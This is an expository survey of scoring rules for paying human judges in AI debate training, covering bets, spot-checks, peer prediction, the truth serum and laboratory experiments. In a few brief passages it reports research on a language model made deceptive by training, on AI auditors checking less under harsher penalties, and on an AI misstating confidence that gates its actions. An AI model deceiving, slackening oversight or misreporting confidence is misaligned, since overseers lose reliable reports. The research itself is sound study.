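The bet's advantage over the quadratic rule is largest when the evidence is weak. A debate that moves the judge from 50 percent to 60 or 40 is worth $1.00 under the bet, ten times its value under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues prove that when the best bet gives a gain of c, the quadratic rule may give only c². They also prove that a trainer who must choose a rule without knowing the prior can't guarantee a gain of more than 32c² under any rule. Much of the bet's advantage therefore comes from knowing the judge's starting probability.

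That knowledge goes out of date as the judge reads. Suppose the opening statements have moved the judge to 80 percent, and the rest of the debate would take them to 90 or 70. With an even bet they will back "true" either way, so they earn nothing extra by reading on. The quadratic rule still offers 10 cents for reading on. A new bet centered on 80 percent would offer about 62 cents, but the trainer would have to ask the judge for their current belief. The judge would then have a reason to lie, because claiming to be at 50 percent would get them an even bet worth $8.00 to them, instead of a choice between two options worth $2.00 each.

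### What the bet gives up

The even bet is the rule that best rewards reading, but it pays the same for every report on one side of 50 percent, so the judge earns nothing extra by stating an exact probability.

Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty strictly best again, while barely weakening the incentive for effort. But a tiny amount also gives only a tiny reason to be exact. The table shows blends of the even bet and the quadratic rule, with the maximum payment kept at $10.

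| Share of payment from the quadratic rule | Gain from reading the debate | Loss from reporting 80% on a belief of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | None |
| 10% | $3.76 | 1 cent |
| 50% | $2.80 | 5 cents |
| 100% | $1.60 | 10 cents |

A one-cent penalty is enough to make a rule strictly proper, but it probably won't stop anyone from rounding. An equal blend of the bet and the quadratic rule keeps 70 percent of the bet's reward for reading and half of the quadratic rule's penalty for misreporting. That seems a more sensible compromise when the debaters' rewards depend on the exact probability.

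The evaluators in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* were paid separately for the two purposes. Besides a bonus for classifying correctly, those chosen for payment could earn $1.15 if a stated probability was within 10 percentage points of the correct one. The experimenters could work out the correct probability from the information each evaluator had seen. A debate trainer can't do that, because they know at most whether the claim is true.

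### When evidence comes in small pieces

So far the judge has either read the whole debate or skipped it. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies an expert who can keep gathering evidence. The expert must state the probability that a coin of unknown bias will land heads, and can first flip it as often as they like at a fixed cost per flip. An expert who reports 50 percent without flipping the coin is as honest as one who reports an estimate based on a thousand flips.

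After n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p, one more flip raises the expected payment by about

p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2n²),

where G″ is the curvature of the earnings curve. The expert stops when this falls below the cost of a flip. If flips cost 1 cent and the quadratic rule pays up to $10, the formula gives about 16 flips for a fair coin and 9 for a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The logarithmic rule on the matched scale gives about 13 for both, because its curvature increases towards the ends of the scale and exactly offsets the fall in p(1 − p).

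To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scale them so that an expert who never flips earns zero on average and a perfectly informed expert earns the same average amount under each rule. They then find the rule that gives the smallest average error when each flip costs the expert little. The average error is about 3 percent above this minimum under the logarithmic rule, 10 percent under the quadratic rule and 17 percent under the spherical rule. If the trainer cares mainly about avoiding very large errors, the quadratic rule does better than the logarithmic rule.

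These differences between rules are small compared with the cost of precision. The quadratic rule needs payments about a third larger than the logarithmic rule's to achieve the same average error. Halving the average error takes 16 times as much money, because the error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payment.

An even bet does badly in this setting because once the expert is sure the coin favors heads, more flips can't change which side they back. They stop without finding out whether it lands heads 70 or 95 percent of the time. Even bets are good at getting a judge to start reading a debate, but the curved rules give the judge more reason to continue after picking a side.

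In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) consider a trainer who does not know how much the judge can learn. They look for the rule with the largest gain in the worst case, and limit the average payment to an honest judge rather than each payment. This allows the logarithmic rule, despite its unlimited penalties. If the trainer does know what the judge can learn, the best rule is again V-shaped.

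When evidence arrives in many small pieces, the best scoring rule depends on how the pieces move beliefs. If the trainer knows only a minimum size for each movement, the quadratic rule is the best smooth rule, because it pays the same for a given movement anywhere on the scale. For coin flips, the logarithmic rule is best, because a flip moves a belief less when the belief is already near 0 or 100 percent. Debates may resemble coin flips, since a judge who is nearly certain has little room to move further. This is another argument for the logarithmic rule when judges assess small subclaims.

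### Risk aversion can strengthen the motive to read

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* studies Li and colleagues' problem for a judge with exponential utility. When the prior is 50 percent, the even bet remains the best rule. But the bet's value to the judge changes, because reading makes it safer as well as more profitable.

The earlier judge, with risk aversion a = 0.1 per dollar, would accept $3.80 in place of a coin toss for $10, and $8.41 in place of a 90 percent chance of $10. Reading the debate is therefore worth $4.61 to them, compared with $4.00 to a risk-neutral judge. For a much more cautious judge, with a = 0.5, the two sums are $1.37 and $4.49, and reading is worth only $3.11. Liu and Saona give an example in which the gain also rises and then falls as risk aversion increases, eventually approaching zero.

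Under the quadratic rule, by contrast, reading means giving up a guaranteed $7.50. Reading is worth $1.32 to the judge with a = 0.1, less than the $1.60 it is worth to someone who doesn't mind risk.

For other priors, the best rule includes a bet that pays something even if it loses. At a prior of 20 percent, Liu and Saona's rule offers the judge with a = 0.1 a choice between two bets. One pays $10 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. The other pays $10 if the claim is true and $6.43 if it is false. The trainer has to know the judge's risk aversion to set the $6.43 payment, and pays out far more than under the $10 and $2.50 options.

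### Effort spread over many subclaims

Li and colleagues prove that scoring each of several subclaims and paying the average, as a trainer would naturally do, can be a very poor way to reward effort. They became interested in the problem through peer grading, where students assess several aspects of each other's work.

Suppose there are ten subclaims, each with a prior of 50 percent. For each one, reading the debate has an independent 10 percent chance of making the judge certain, and otherwise leaves them at 50 percent. If the trainer picks one subclaim at random and pays by the even $10 bet, reading is worth 50 cents. If the judge picks the subclaim after reading, they have a 65 percent chance of being sure of at least one, and reading is worth $3.26.

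Letting the judge choose has a drawback for debate training, where the trainer needs a careful answer on every subclaim. Once the judge has settled one subclaim, they have no financial reason to study the other nine. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) deals with people who decide separately how much work to do on each task. Li and colleagues explain that the remedy in that setting is to require several correct predictions instead of one.

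That paper also gives 2c/p as the smallest budget that can motivate work on a single task, where c is the cost of the work and p is the chance that it settles the question. If checking a subclaim takes $1 of the judge's time and settles the question half the time, no proper rule with a maximum payment below $4 will motivate them to do it.

### Measuring a belief without changing it

*Robust scoring rules* (Tsakas, 2020) has the opposite aim of eliciting people's beliefs without encouraging them to gather information. For example, a political campaign may want to know what voters think of a proposed project. If the survey payments led respondents to read about the project, their answers would no longer represent the voters who weren't surveyed. Tsakas calls a scoring rule robust if people do best by gathering no information and honestly reporting their existing beliefs.

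The payment must then be curved enough to reward honesty but not so curved that it rewards research. In a common model, attention costs κ dollars per unit of expected reduction in entropy, measured with natural logarithms. For a person at 50 percent, a small amount of attention that gives their belief a variance of v costs about 2κv. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of M, that attention raises their expected payment by Mv. If M is no more than 2κ, the increase doesn't exceed the cost, so the rule is robust.

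If the debate in the running example costs the judge $1 of attention under this model, κ is about $2.72 and the limit is $5.43. With a payment of $6, the judge would gain by skimming the debate but not by reading all of it. A trainer who wants effort has to offer at least $5.43, because a judge at 50 percent with these costs won't even skim for less.

Tsakas proves that robust rules exist for a broad family of attention costs. Scaling down the payments of any proper rule also brings the report as close as the experimenter likes to the person's original belief. Pęski and Stewart mention that Clark and Friesen kept the quadratic payments in their experiment small for a related reason, to avoid distorting behavior in the main task. But small payments give people little reason to report exactly.

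Debate researchers might want a robust rule when they ask judges for a probability before the debate begins. A large payment at that point could prompt judges to look up the answer, and the researchers would then underestimate how much the debate changed the judges' minds.

### What the models leave out about people

In all these models, people foresee how much they might learn. Real judges may get this wrong, especially if overconfident. Someone who is wrongly 95 percent sure after a glance at the debate will think that even learning the full truth would add only about 48 cents to their quadratic payment. If they were 50 percent sure, they would expect it to add $2.50. The payment therefore gives overconfident judges the least reason to check their views.

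The models also assume that people update their beliefs correctly, so more information can only help on average. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that jargon and fallacies moved judges towards whichever side used them. Paying judges to read such a debate more closely might make them more vulnerable to these tactics. Tsakas explicitly leaves out attitudes to risk and mistakes in updating.

A payment for accuracy also rewards judges for using information from any source. A judge could earn more by pasting the question into a chatbot than by following the argument, and the trainer would then get the chatbot's estimate instead of the judge's. To train debaters on what persuades people, the trainer has to control the judge's sources as well as the payment.

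People seem to work harder for more money. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), subjects with higher incentives spent 12 more seconds on each attention task and were more accurate. Ten extra seconds were associated with a rise of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy, so if the extra time caused the improvement, 12 seconds would add nearly 4 points. Ten rounds of practice were associated with the same 3.2-point gain, so for judges who will read many debates, practice may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than a larger bonus.

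## Paying for a probability when the truth is never checked

A proper scoring rule takes the true outcome as one of its inputs, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) points out. For most claims in a debate, the trainer doesn't have that outcome. The trainer can base payment on the few claims whose truth is known or worth the expense of finding out. Otherwise, they have to base it on a substitute for the truth, such as an expert's verdict or another judge's report.

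### Mixing in claims with known answers

A trainer can mix claims with known answers in with the others, pay for those using a proper scoring rule, and pay a flat fee for the rest. Teachers do something similar when students grade each other's work. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023) describes adding submissions whose true grade the teacher already knows, either instead of regrading some of the students' work or in addition to it.

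Suppose one claim in five has a known answer and judges can't tell which. Each report then has a 20 percent chance of counting toward payment. With a quadratic payment of up to $10, misreporting by ten percentage points costs a judge an average of 2 cents, compared with 10 cents if every answer were known, but an honest report still earns the most on average.

If judges can recognize the known claims, they have no financial reason to be careful with the others. Even a rough guess at which claims are known weakens the incentive. Suppose a third of the claims look easy, and half of these have known answers, compared with only 5 percent of the claims that look hard. The overall share of claims with known answers is still one in five. Reading a debate that moves a judge from 50 percent to 90 or 10 was worth $1.60 when payment was certain. It is now worth 80 cents if the claim looks easy and 8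 cents if it looks hard. A judge may therefore read the easy debates and skip the hard ones. The trainer is unlikely to notice, because five out of six known claims look easy.

This problem is hard to avoid because the claims with known answers are usually the ones someone was able to settle. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, note that one scheme that uses such "golden tasks" assumes people follow the same strategy on every task. A trainer can make known claims harder by withholding information from the judge, as debate researchers do when they ask about a story the judge hasn't read, or can plant a bug in working software. Either way, the claims must still resemble the ones the trainer really wants judged.

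### Checking a random share of claims

The trainer can also wait until the judge has reported, pick some claims at random and pay for a thorough investigation of each. If c is the chance of a check and F is the flat sum for an unchecked claim, the judge expects

c × (expected score) + (1 − c) × F.

As long as c doesn't depend on the report, the rule is still proper, so honest reports have the highest expected reward however rare the checks are. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking people whether ten scientific studies would replicate. The trainer can reward honest answers about all ten as long as there is a chance that someone will repeat at least one of the studies.

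*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyzes this scheme for students who grade each other. A teaching assistant regrades a random share of the work. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on that share and a constant reward on the rest. A student's best strategy doesn't depend on what other students do. A system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

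If judging takes effort, the checks can't be too rare. Suppose half of all claims are true, and reading a debate costs the judge $1 of effort and gives them the right verdict 90 percent of the time. An equally accurate checker examines some of the claims, and the judge earns $10 for matching the checker and nothing if there is no check. A guess matches the checker half the time, and a verdict based on reading matches 82 percent of the time. Reading therefore pays only if c × $10 × 0.32 is at least $1, where c is the fraction of claims checked. Zarkoob and colleagues give the general form of this condition. Here it requires the trainer to check 31 percent of the claims. A $20 prize would cut that to 16 percent, while a $3 prize would not be enough even if the trainer checked everything.

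Raising the prize to make up for rare checks works for a risk-neutral judge, but it increases a risk-averse judge's center bias, as it did when the trainer paid for one report drawn at random. If the trainer raises the maximum payment to keep the average incentive constant, the judge with a = 0.1 should report as follows, based on the earlier formula linking payment size to distortion.

| Chance of a check | Maximum payment | Best report at a belief of 80% | Best report at a belief of 99% |
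|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | 72% | 97% |
| 50% | $20 | 67% | 94% |
| 20% | $50 | 60% | 81% |
| 10% | $100 | 56% | 69% |
| 2% | $500 | 51% | 54% |

At a check rate of 2 percent, the reports contain almost no information. Paying judges with chances to win a fixed prize avoids this. But an honest judge who is 80 percent sure of each claim would win the $500 prize only about once in 60 claims and earn just the flat fee for the rest.

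The chance of a check must also not depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose a judge is 70 percent sure that a program has no bug. If there is a bug, someone will find it 30 percent of the time, but if there is none, the trainer can confirm that only 10 percent of the time. The judge is paid only for claims that someone settles. Among those, the probability of no bug is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.09), or about 44 percent, so reporting 44 percent pays best, even though the judge believes 70. Lehmann describes an extreme case, in which a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. The employee's best answer is zero, because a bankrupt firm can't pay.

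Finally, the trainer has to keep checking even when it no longer seems worthwhile. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. Harsher penalties discourage errors, which gives the auditor less reason to look for them. Similarly, a trainer who checks only when they suspect mistakes would stop once judges became honest, so it is better to fix the check rate in advance.

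### When the chance of a check depends on the report

A trainer who can check only a few reports may want to check the confident ones, where a mistake does the most harm. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a working peer-grading system that picks work to check uniformly at random by default but lets the instructor target high grades instead. When a scoring rule is used, targeting checks this way gives judges a reason to misreport.

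Suppose the trainer pays $10 for every unchecked report and a quadratic score of up to $10 for every checked one. The trainer checks half of the reports that are at least 90 percent or at most 10 percent, and a tenth of the rest. A judge who is 95 percent sure and reports 95 percent expects to lose 48 cents if checked, or 24 cents on average across checked and unchecked reports. Reporting 89 percent raises the expected loss to 51 cents if checked, but lowers the average to 5 cents because only a tenth of those reports are checked. Any judge whose belief is between 90 and about 99.7 percent does best by reporting 89 percent. The trainer would see almost no confident reports and might conclude that the debates were unpersuasive.

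If unchecked reports earn nothing, the same policy encourages judges to exaggerate so that their reports get checked. A judge with no idea whether the claim is true expects to earn 75 cents by reporting 50 percent and $2.95 by reporting 90 percent.

The trainer can keep uneven checks and restore the incentive for honesty by dividing each score by the chance that its report would be checked, and paying nothing for unchecked reports. A report with a 10 percent chance of a check then earns up to $100 if checked, and one with a 50 percent chance earns up to $20. On average, every report earns what it would have earned with certain checks. These larger payments bring back the problem of risk aversion, so it is safer to adjust the chances of winning a fixed prize. If one report is five times as likely to be checked as another, the trainer gives it a fifth of the other's chance of winning for the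 same score when checked.

Checking some verdicts more often than others can even save money if the rates are chosen carefully. Zarkoob and colleagues find the design that needs the fewest checks when judges give one of two verdicts and earn a reward only if they match the checker. Suppose 80 percent of claims are true, judges and checkers are each right 90 percent of the time, reading a claim costs $1 and the reward is $20. If every report is equally likely to be checked, the trainer must check 62.5 percent of them, because a lazy judge who always says "true" will often match the checker. In the best design, the trainer checks 36 percent of "false" verdicts and 13 percent of "true" ones, or about 19 percent of all reports. A "false" verdict is then more likely to earn the reward, so always saying "true" no longer has an advantage.

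Under this design, a trainer who has checked a claim for one judge must sometimes ignore the result when paying another judge of the same claim. Always using it would raise the second judge's chance of being checked above the rate that balances the incentives. The trainer must also know how often claims are true and how accurate judges are, and gets only a verdict from each judge.

### Scoring against a better-informed verdict

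When no investigation can settle a claim, the trainer can ask people who know more than the judge, such as specialists or a panel that has read a much longer debate, and score the judge against their answer. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes peer grading this way. A student predicts whether a classmate's homework is correct, and the scoring rule treats the instructor's opinion as the truth.

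A judge paid this way does best by reporting the probability that the panel will call the claim true. If the panel accepts true claims with probability s and false ones with probability f, a judge with belief p should report

ps + (1 − p)f.

With a panel that is right 90 percent of the time on both true and false claims, a judge who believes 80 percent should report 74, and one who believes 99 should report 89. Like center bias, this shortfall compounds over many subclaims. If the trainer knows the panel's error rates, they can recover the judge's beliefs by reversing the formula.

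They can't do this when the panel's errors depend on the argument. Suppose a judge sees that an argument is empty jargon and gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true, but expects the jargon to persuade the panel 70 percent of the time. To maximize their expected payment, the judge should report 70 percent. The debater then earns a high reward for the jargon, even though it didn't persuade the judge.

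In a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, scoring people's forecasts against those of experts worked about as well as scoring them against the truth. The 1,284 participants, recruited online, each completed ten forecasting tasks. Some participants were scored on what happened, some on how closely they matched a team of forecasters with excellent records, and some not at all. Both scored groups were significantly more accurate than the unscored group, and the small difference between them was not significant. The two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

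Lehmann cautions that participants probably thought the experts' forecasts were close to the truth. If so, predicting the experts was nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. But people who know something the experts are likely to miss, such as a debate judge who has noticed a subtle flaw, have a reason to leave it out of their report.

### Scoring judges against one another

When no experts are available, the trainer can compare judges with each other. The simplest way is to pay two judges when their verdicts match, but this rewards them for guessing the popular answer. In Lehmann's example, two people earn money for giving a picture the same label. One of them recognizes an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because the other person probably won't know the species.

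Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, pays a judge for helping to predict another judge's report. Suppose nine claims in ten are sound, and reading a debate gives each judge the right impression 80 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| What the first judge thinks | Chance that the second judge finds the claim flawed |
|---|---|
| Has not read the debate | 26% |
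| The claim is flawed | 38% |
| The claim is sound | 22% |

A judge who finds a flaw still thinks the second judge will probably say "sound", so a simple payment for matching would lead the first judge to hide the flaw. Under peer prediction, the trainer converts the first judge's report into a probability that the second judge will say "flawed": 38 percent if the first says "flawed" and 22 percent if the first says "sound". The trainer scores this prediction with a proper rule, using the second judge's report as the outcome. If the second judge is honest, the first judge's honest report produces the right prediction. With a quadratic payment of up to $10, lying costs the first judge 28 cents on average.

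That guarantee depends on the second judge being honest. If both judges say "sound" about every claim, they do better than honest judges, without reading anything:

| What both judges do | Average payment to each |
|---|---|
| Read the debate and report honestly | $8.13 |
| Always say "sound" | $9.53 |
| Always say "flawed" | $6.21 |

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Honest reporting is an equilibrium here, but so is everyone always saying "sound".

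Later schemes make such empty agreement less profitable by comparing several claims. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called correlated agreement. Judges gain when they agree about the same claim and lose when one judge's verdict on a claim matches the other's verdict on a different claim. Two judges who always say "sound" agree 100 percent of the time in both cases, so they score zero. Honest judges in the example agree 68 percent of the time on the same claim and 62 percent of the time on different claims, so they score slightly above zero.

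Gao and colleagues show that judges can get around this too, if they all notice something irrelevant. In peer grading it might be the length of an essay. In debate, two judges might say "sound" whenever the debater defending the claim wrote more. If that debater writes more half the time, the judges agree on 100 percent of shared claims and 50 percent of mismatched ones. Their margin is then 50 percentage points, compared with about 6 for honest judges. Debaters would quickly learn to write more. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme that uses only the reports, without advance information about how judges' impressions are related, can never guarantee that honest reporting earns the most.

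Gao and colleagues found that preventing this with occasional checks takes more checks under peer prediction than when unchecked claims earn a flat sum. This held for every suitable peer-prediction scheme they knew of. In both cases the checks have to make up for the effort of reading, but under peer prediction they also have to outweigh the profit from coordinating, which a flat sum doesn't offer.

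### The Bayesian truth serum

Basic peer prediction requires the trainer to know the percentages in the first table. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gets this information from the judges. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts what share of the others will give each verdict. The method pays judges for accurate predictions and for verdicts that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted.

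In the example, an honest judge who finds a flaw predicts that 38 percent of the others will say "flawed", and one who finds none predicts 22 percent. If the claim is flawed, 80 percent of judges say so, while the average prediction is about 35 percent. If the claim is sound, only 20 percent say "flawed", while the average prediction is about 25 percent. In both cases the correct verdict is more common than predicted. A judge who finds a flaw should therefore expect "flawed" to pay more, even though they think most people will say "sound".

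This method works only if the judges start with the same beliefs and interpret evidence in the same way. Lehmann points to published data in which people's starting beliefs differ widely. The original version also needs many judges for each claim, although later versions need only two or three. Judges give a verdict instead of a probability, and they can still earn at least as much by agreeing on a false answer.

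Attitudes to risk can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Zhang and colleagues note that existing peer-prediction schemes reward honesty only on average, so they depend on people valuing each extra point equally. People don't value points this way when a trainer gives a bonus only to top scorers. One scheme, the peer truth serum, pays more for agreement on rare answers. In the example, honest judges have a 10 percent chance of agreeing on "flawed", the best-paid result. A judge who says "flawed" every time raises that chance to 26 percent, though their average payment falls. Using the score to set each judge's chance of winning a prize solves this, but makes their pay depend more on luck.

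### Does it make people more honest?

The clearest direct test of peer prediction found that it made people less honest than fixed pay did. In a 2014 experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, participants repeatedly received a signal and reported it. Lehmann recounts that those paid by peer prediction soon coordinated on false reports that earned more, while those on fixed pay told the truth more often. The conditions favored fixed pay because honesty took no effort and participants had many rounds to learn to coordinate. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody had told the participants that it was an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly.

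Results for the truth serum look better, but most of the studies didn't test the payment itself. The researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people giving away real money donated 44 percent of their earnings. People asked only what they would donate said 77 percent, compared with 47 percent among those also told that honesty paid. Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect on votes to fund a public good. The share in favor was 81 percent when the vote was hypothetical, 66 percent when participants in a hypothetical vote were told that honesty paid, and 40 percent when the money was real.

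A trainer could use the same statement, but under the truth serum it is true only if the other judges are honest and start with the same beliefs. Paid judges who talk to each other may find out if these conditions don't hold. With random checks and payment in chances of a prize, the statement is true whatever the other judges do.

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee gives better evidence, because the researchers explained the payments in full and made no claim about honesty. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the real one, and could do an extra unpaid task to get a clue. Those who bet on the truth did the most extra tasks. Those who bet on other participants' answers did fewer, but significantly more than those on flat pay, so payment based on other people's reports can motivate effort. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, concludes that the evidence doesn't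 yet justify using them in practice, largely because people can't follow how most of them work.

AI systems may be better suited to these schemes than people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, rewarded language models for answers that helped a third model predict other models' answers. This reward restored most of the truthfulness a model had lost when earlier training made it deceptive, even when the predicting model was about 60 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared starting beliefs unrealistic, but prove that honesty is approximately optimal without it if the group is large and varied enough. Their experiments involved no human judges.

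### When the report decides what is examined next

In a debate that splits claims into subclaims, the judge's reports may determine which subclaim the debaters examine next, and usually only that subclaim gets an outcome. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes Chen and Kash's model of this situation and explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer makes honest reporting the best strategy.

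Suppose a judge thinks subclaim A is 60 percent likely to be true and subclaim B 95 percent. The trainer investigates whichever subclaim the judge rates lower, and uses the quadratic rule to pay the judge up to $10 for the probability reported for it. If the judge is honest, the trainer investigates A and the judge expects $7.60. If the judge instead reports 96 percent for A, the trainer investigates B and the judge expects $9.53, so the judge gains by hiding the doubt that the trainer wanted to investigate.

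The remedy is to give every subclaim some chance of investigation and divide the score by that chance. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) calls the result a decision scoring rule. If the trainer investigates the lower-rated subclaim 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent, the judge can be paid up to $11.11 for the first and $100 for the second. The judge's average payment is then the same as if the trainer always scored both. An honest judge earns $17.13 on average, while a judge who reports 96 percent for A earns $15.83. The drawback is that the trainer uses one investigation in ten on the less doubtful subclaim. The rare $100 payment would also distort a risk-averse judge's reports, so it is again safer to pay in chances of a prize.

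*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers an alternative for trainers who don't want to choose at random. Two or more forecasters compete, and whatever one gains the others lose. If two judges are each paid their own score minus the other's, steering the trainer towards an easy subclaim raises both scores and so benefits neither. But a judge who knows more than their rival about one subclaim could still gain by steering the trainer towards it.

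A judge may also care what happens next for reasons unrelated to the score. Suppose the debate continues only if the judge reports less than 50 percent, and continuing gives the judge extra work that is worth 50 cents to them. A judge who is 60 percent sure loses only 12 cents on average by reporting 49 percent, so they report 49, as would any judge whose belief is between 50 and 71 percent. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) designs payments that compensate for such interests. Here the trainer could pay judges an extra 50 cents when a debate ends early.

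In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) keep the payments and move the threshold. They study an AI system whose reported confidence is scored for accuracy and also determines whether it may act. Applied to the judge, their solution is to continue the debate only if the report is about 28 percent or less. For a judge who believes 50 percent, reporting 28 costs almost exactly the 50 cents that the extra work is worth. Judges who believe between 28 and 50 percent therefore report 28, and judges above 50 don't lower their reports to 28. The debate continues in the right cases, but the trainer can't use the reports to set graded rewards for the debaters when beliefs fall between 28 and 50 percent, because all those beliefs produce the same report. The trainer also has to know how much the judge values the extra work. The earlier remedy of using different judges for later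 subclaims removes the judge's interest in that work, but not the temptation to steer the trainer towards an easy subclaim.

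## Laboratory tests where the true probability is known

To test whether a payment rule elicits honest beliefs, an experimenter has to know what participants believe, and the simplest way is to give them the belief. The experimenter tells participants how many balls in a bag are red, asks how likely a red draw is, and pays for the answer under the rule being tested. Any answer other than the true probability counts as a false report. Participants who understand the question and trust the experimenter know the right answer, so if they still give a different one, the payment rule is a plausible cause.

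### The binarized rule against the quadratic rule

Hossain and Okui used this design to compare their binarized rule, which pays in chances of a prize, with the quadratic rule paid in money. They showed urns of 100 red, blue and black balls in known proportions to 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. After ten unpaid practice rounds, each student made one paid report under each rule. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 yen times the squared error. Under the binarized rule, students either gained 600 yen or lost 200, and an honest report earned the same on average as under the quadratic rule.

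The typical error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule. When the true probability rose by 10 points, the average report rose by 9.2 points under the binarized rule and 8.4 under the quadratic rule. Both figures are below 10, so the binarized rule seems to have reduced center bias without removing it.

Risk aversion explains at least part of the difference. The students had earlier priced several lotteries, and those who set cautious prices gave reports closer to 50 percent under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized rule. In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated companies' earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. In that task, even a risk-averse person does best by reporting an honest estimate under the quadratic rule, and the two rules performed equally well.

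Each student had used both rules, however, and might have guessed that the experimenters were comparing them. Hossain and Okui also left out some answers they considered abnormal. In *Replication* (2020), Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh avoided both problems. They kept every answer and compared two groups of students in Melbourne, 60 who started with the binarized rule and 60 who started with the quadratic rule. Each urn held 100 balls, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 were red.

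When the odds were uneven, reports missed the truth by about 10 points on average under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule, a borderline statistically significant difference. The difference came from the 72 students whom a separate test classed as risk-averse, whose average error was 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule. The other students did about equally well under both rules.

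In the same data, reports under the binarized rule were still too close to 50 percent, although Erkal and colleagues had shown that it works better than the quadratic rule for risk-averse people. In the uneven urns, the true probabilities were 32.5 points away from 50 percent on average, but reports under the binarized rule were only 25 points away for risk-averse students and 23 for risk-neutral students. In theory, the rule gives nobody a reason to report a probability closer to 50 percent than they believe.

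### Showing people the payments and hiding them

Danz and colleagues asked whether the incentives make reports more honest. If they do, people who can see exactly what each report earns should report more truthfully than people who can't. Danz and colleagues call this a weak condition for *behavioral incentive compatibility*, which means that a rule works with real people as well as in theory.

The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a student saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer had picked the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent. The student moved a slider to report that chance, and the binarized rule turned the report into a chance of winning $8. The student then saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn and made a new report after each. Two of the 30 reports counted for payment.

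Everyone read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning the prize. What else they learned depended on which of five groups, each of about 60 students, they were in:

- The first group saw the payments in numbers. As they moved the slider, the screen displayed the chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. They also read how the procedure worked and got feedback after each round.
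- The second group had all this and a calculator, which combined the two chances into one overall chance for any belief they typed in.
- The third group had only the statement that accuracy pays best.
- The fourth group had that statement and a verbal description of the procedure, which compares the report with two random numbers.
- The fifth group started with only the statement, but after each round learned what chance of winning their reports had earned.

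The table gives the share of false reports about the stated odds, before any balls were drawn. The last two columns divide up the false reports for uneven odds. (The few that remain were on the wrong side of 50 percent.)

| What participants saw | All odds | Even odds | Uneven odds | Uneven: too close to 50% | Uneven: too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in numbers | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
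| Numbers and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| "Accuracy pays best" only | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

Students who saw the payments made nearly twice as many false reports as those who had only the statement, and more than half of their reports were false when the odds were uneven. Only 15 percent of the students who saw the payments got all ten odds right, compared with 50 percent of those who had only the statement.

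Slips with the slider can't explain this, because every group used the same slider and the average false report was about 17 points off. In their *Online Appendices* (2022), Danz and colleagues repeat the count, treating reports as false only if they were off by more than 5 points. For uneven odds, 40.6 percent of reports were still false among students who saw the numbers, against 14.7 percent among those who had only the statement. They also estimate that the average report moved 22 percent of the way from the truth towards 50 percent with the numbers, and 3 percent without them. This shift was stronger at 20 and 80 percent than at 30 and 70. On average, students who saw the numbers and knew that the chance was 80 percent reported about 71.

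At first, the feedback group reported as honestly as the group with only the statement, but within four rounds it made as many false reports as the students who saw the numbers from the start. This is a risk for anyone who employs the same judges for many debates, because the judges will discover the payments even if nobody shows them.

In Danz and colleagues' own breakdown, most of the extra false reports in this group were too extreme, which fits poorly with their description of the rise as growing center bias. One possible reason is that these students saw only the chance they had earned for the urn the computer had picked. That was usually the likelier urn, and for that urn a more extreme report always earns a better chance. The feedback test is therefore good evidence that learning the payments makes people misreport, but weak evidence that it pulls their reports toward the center.

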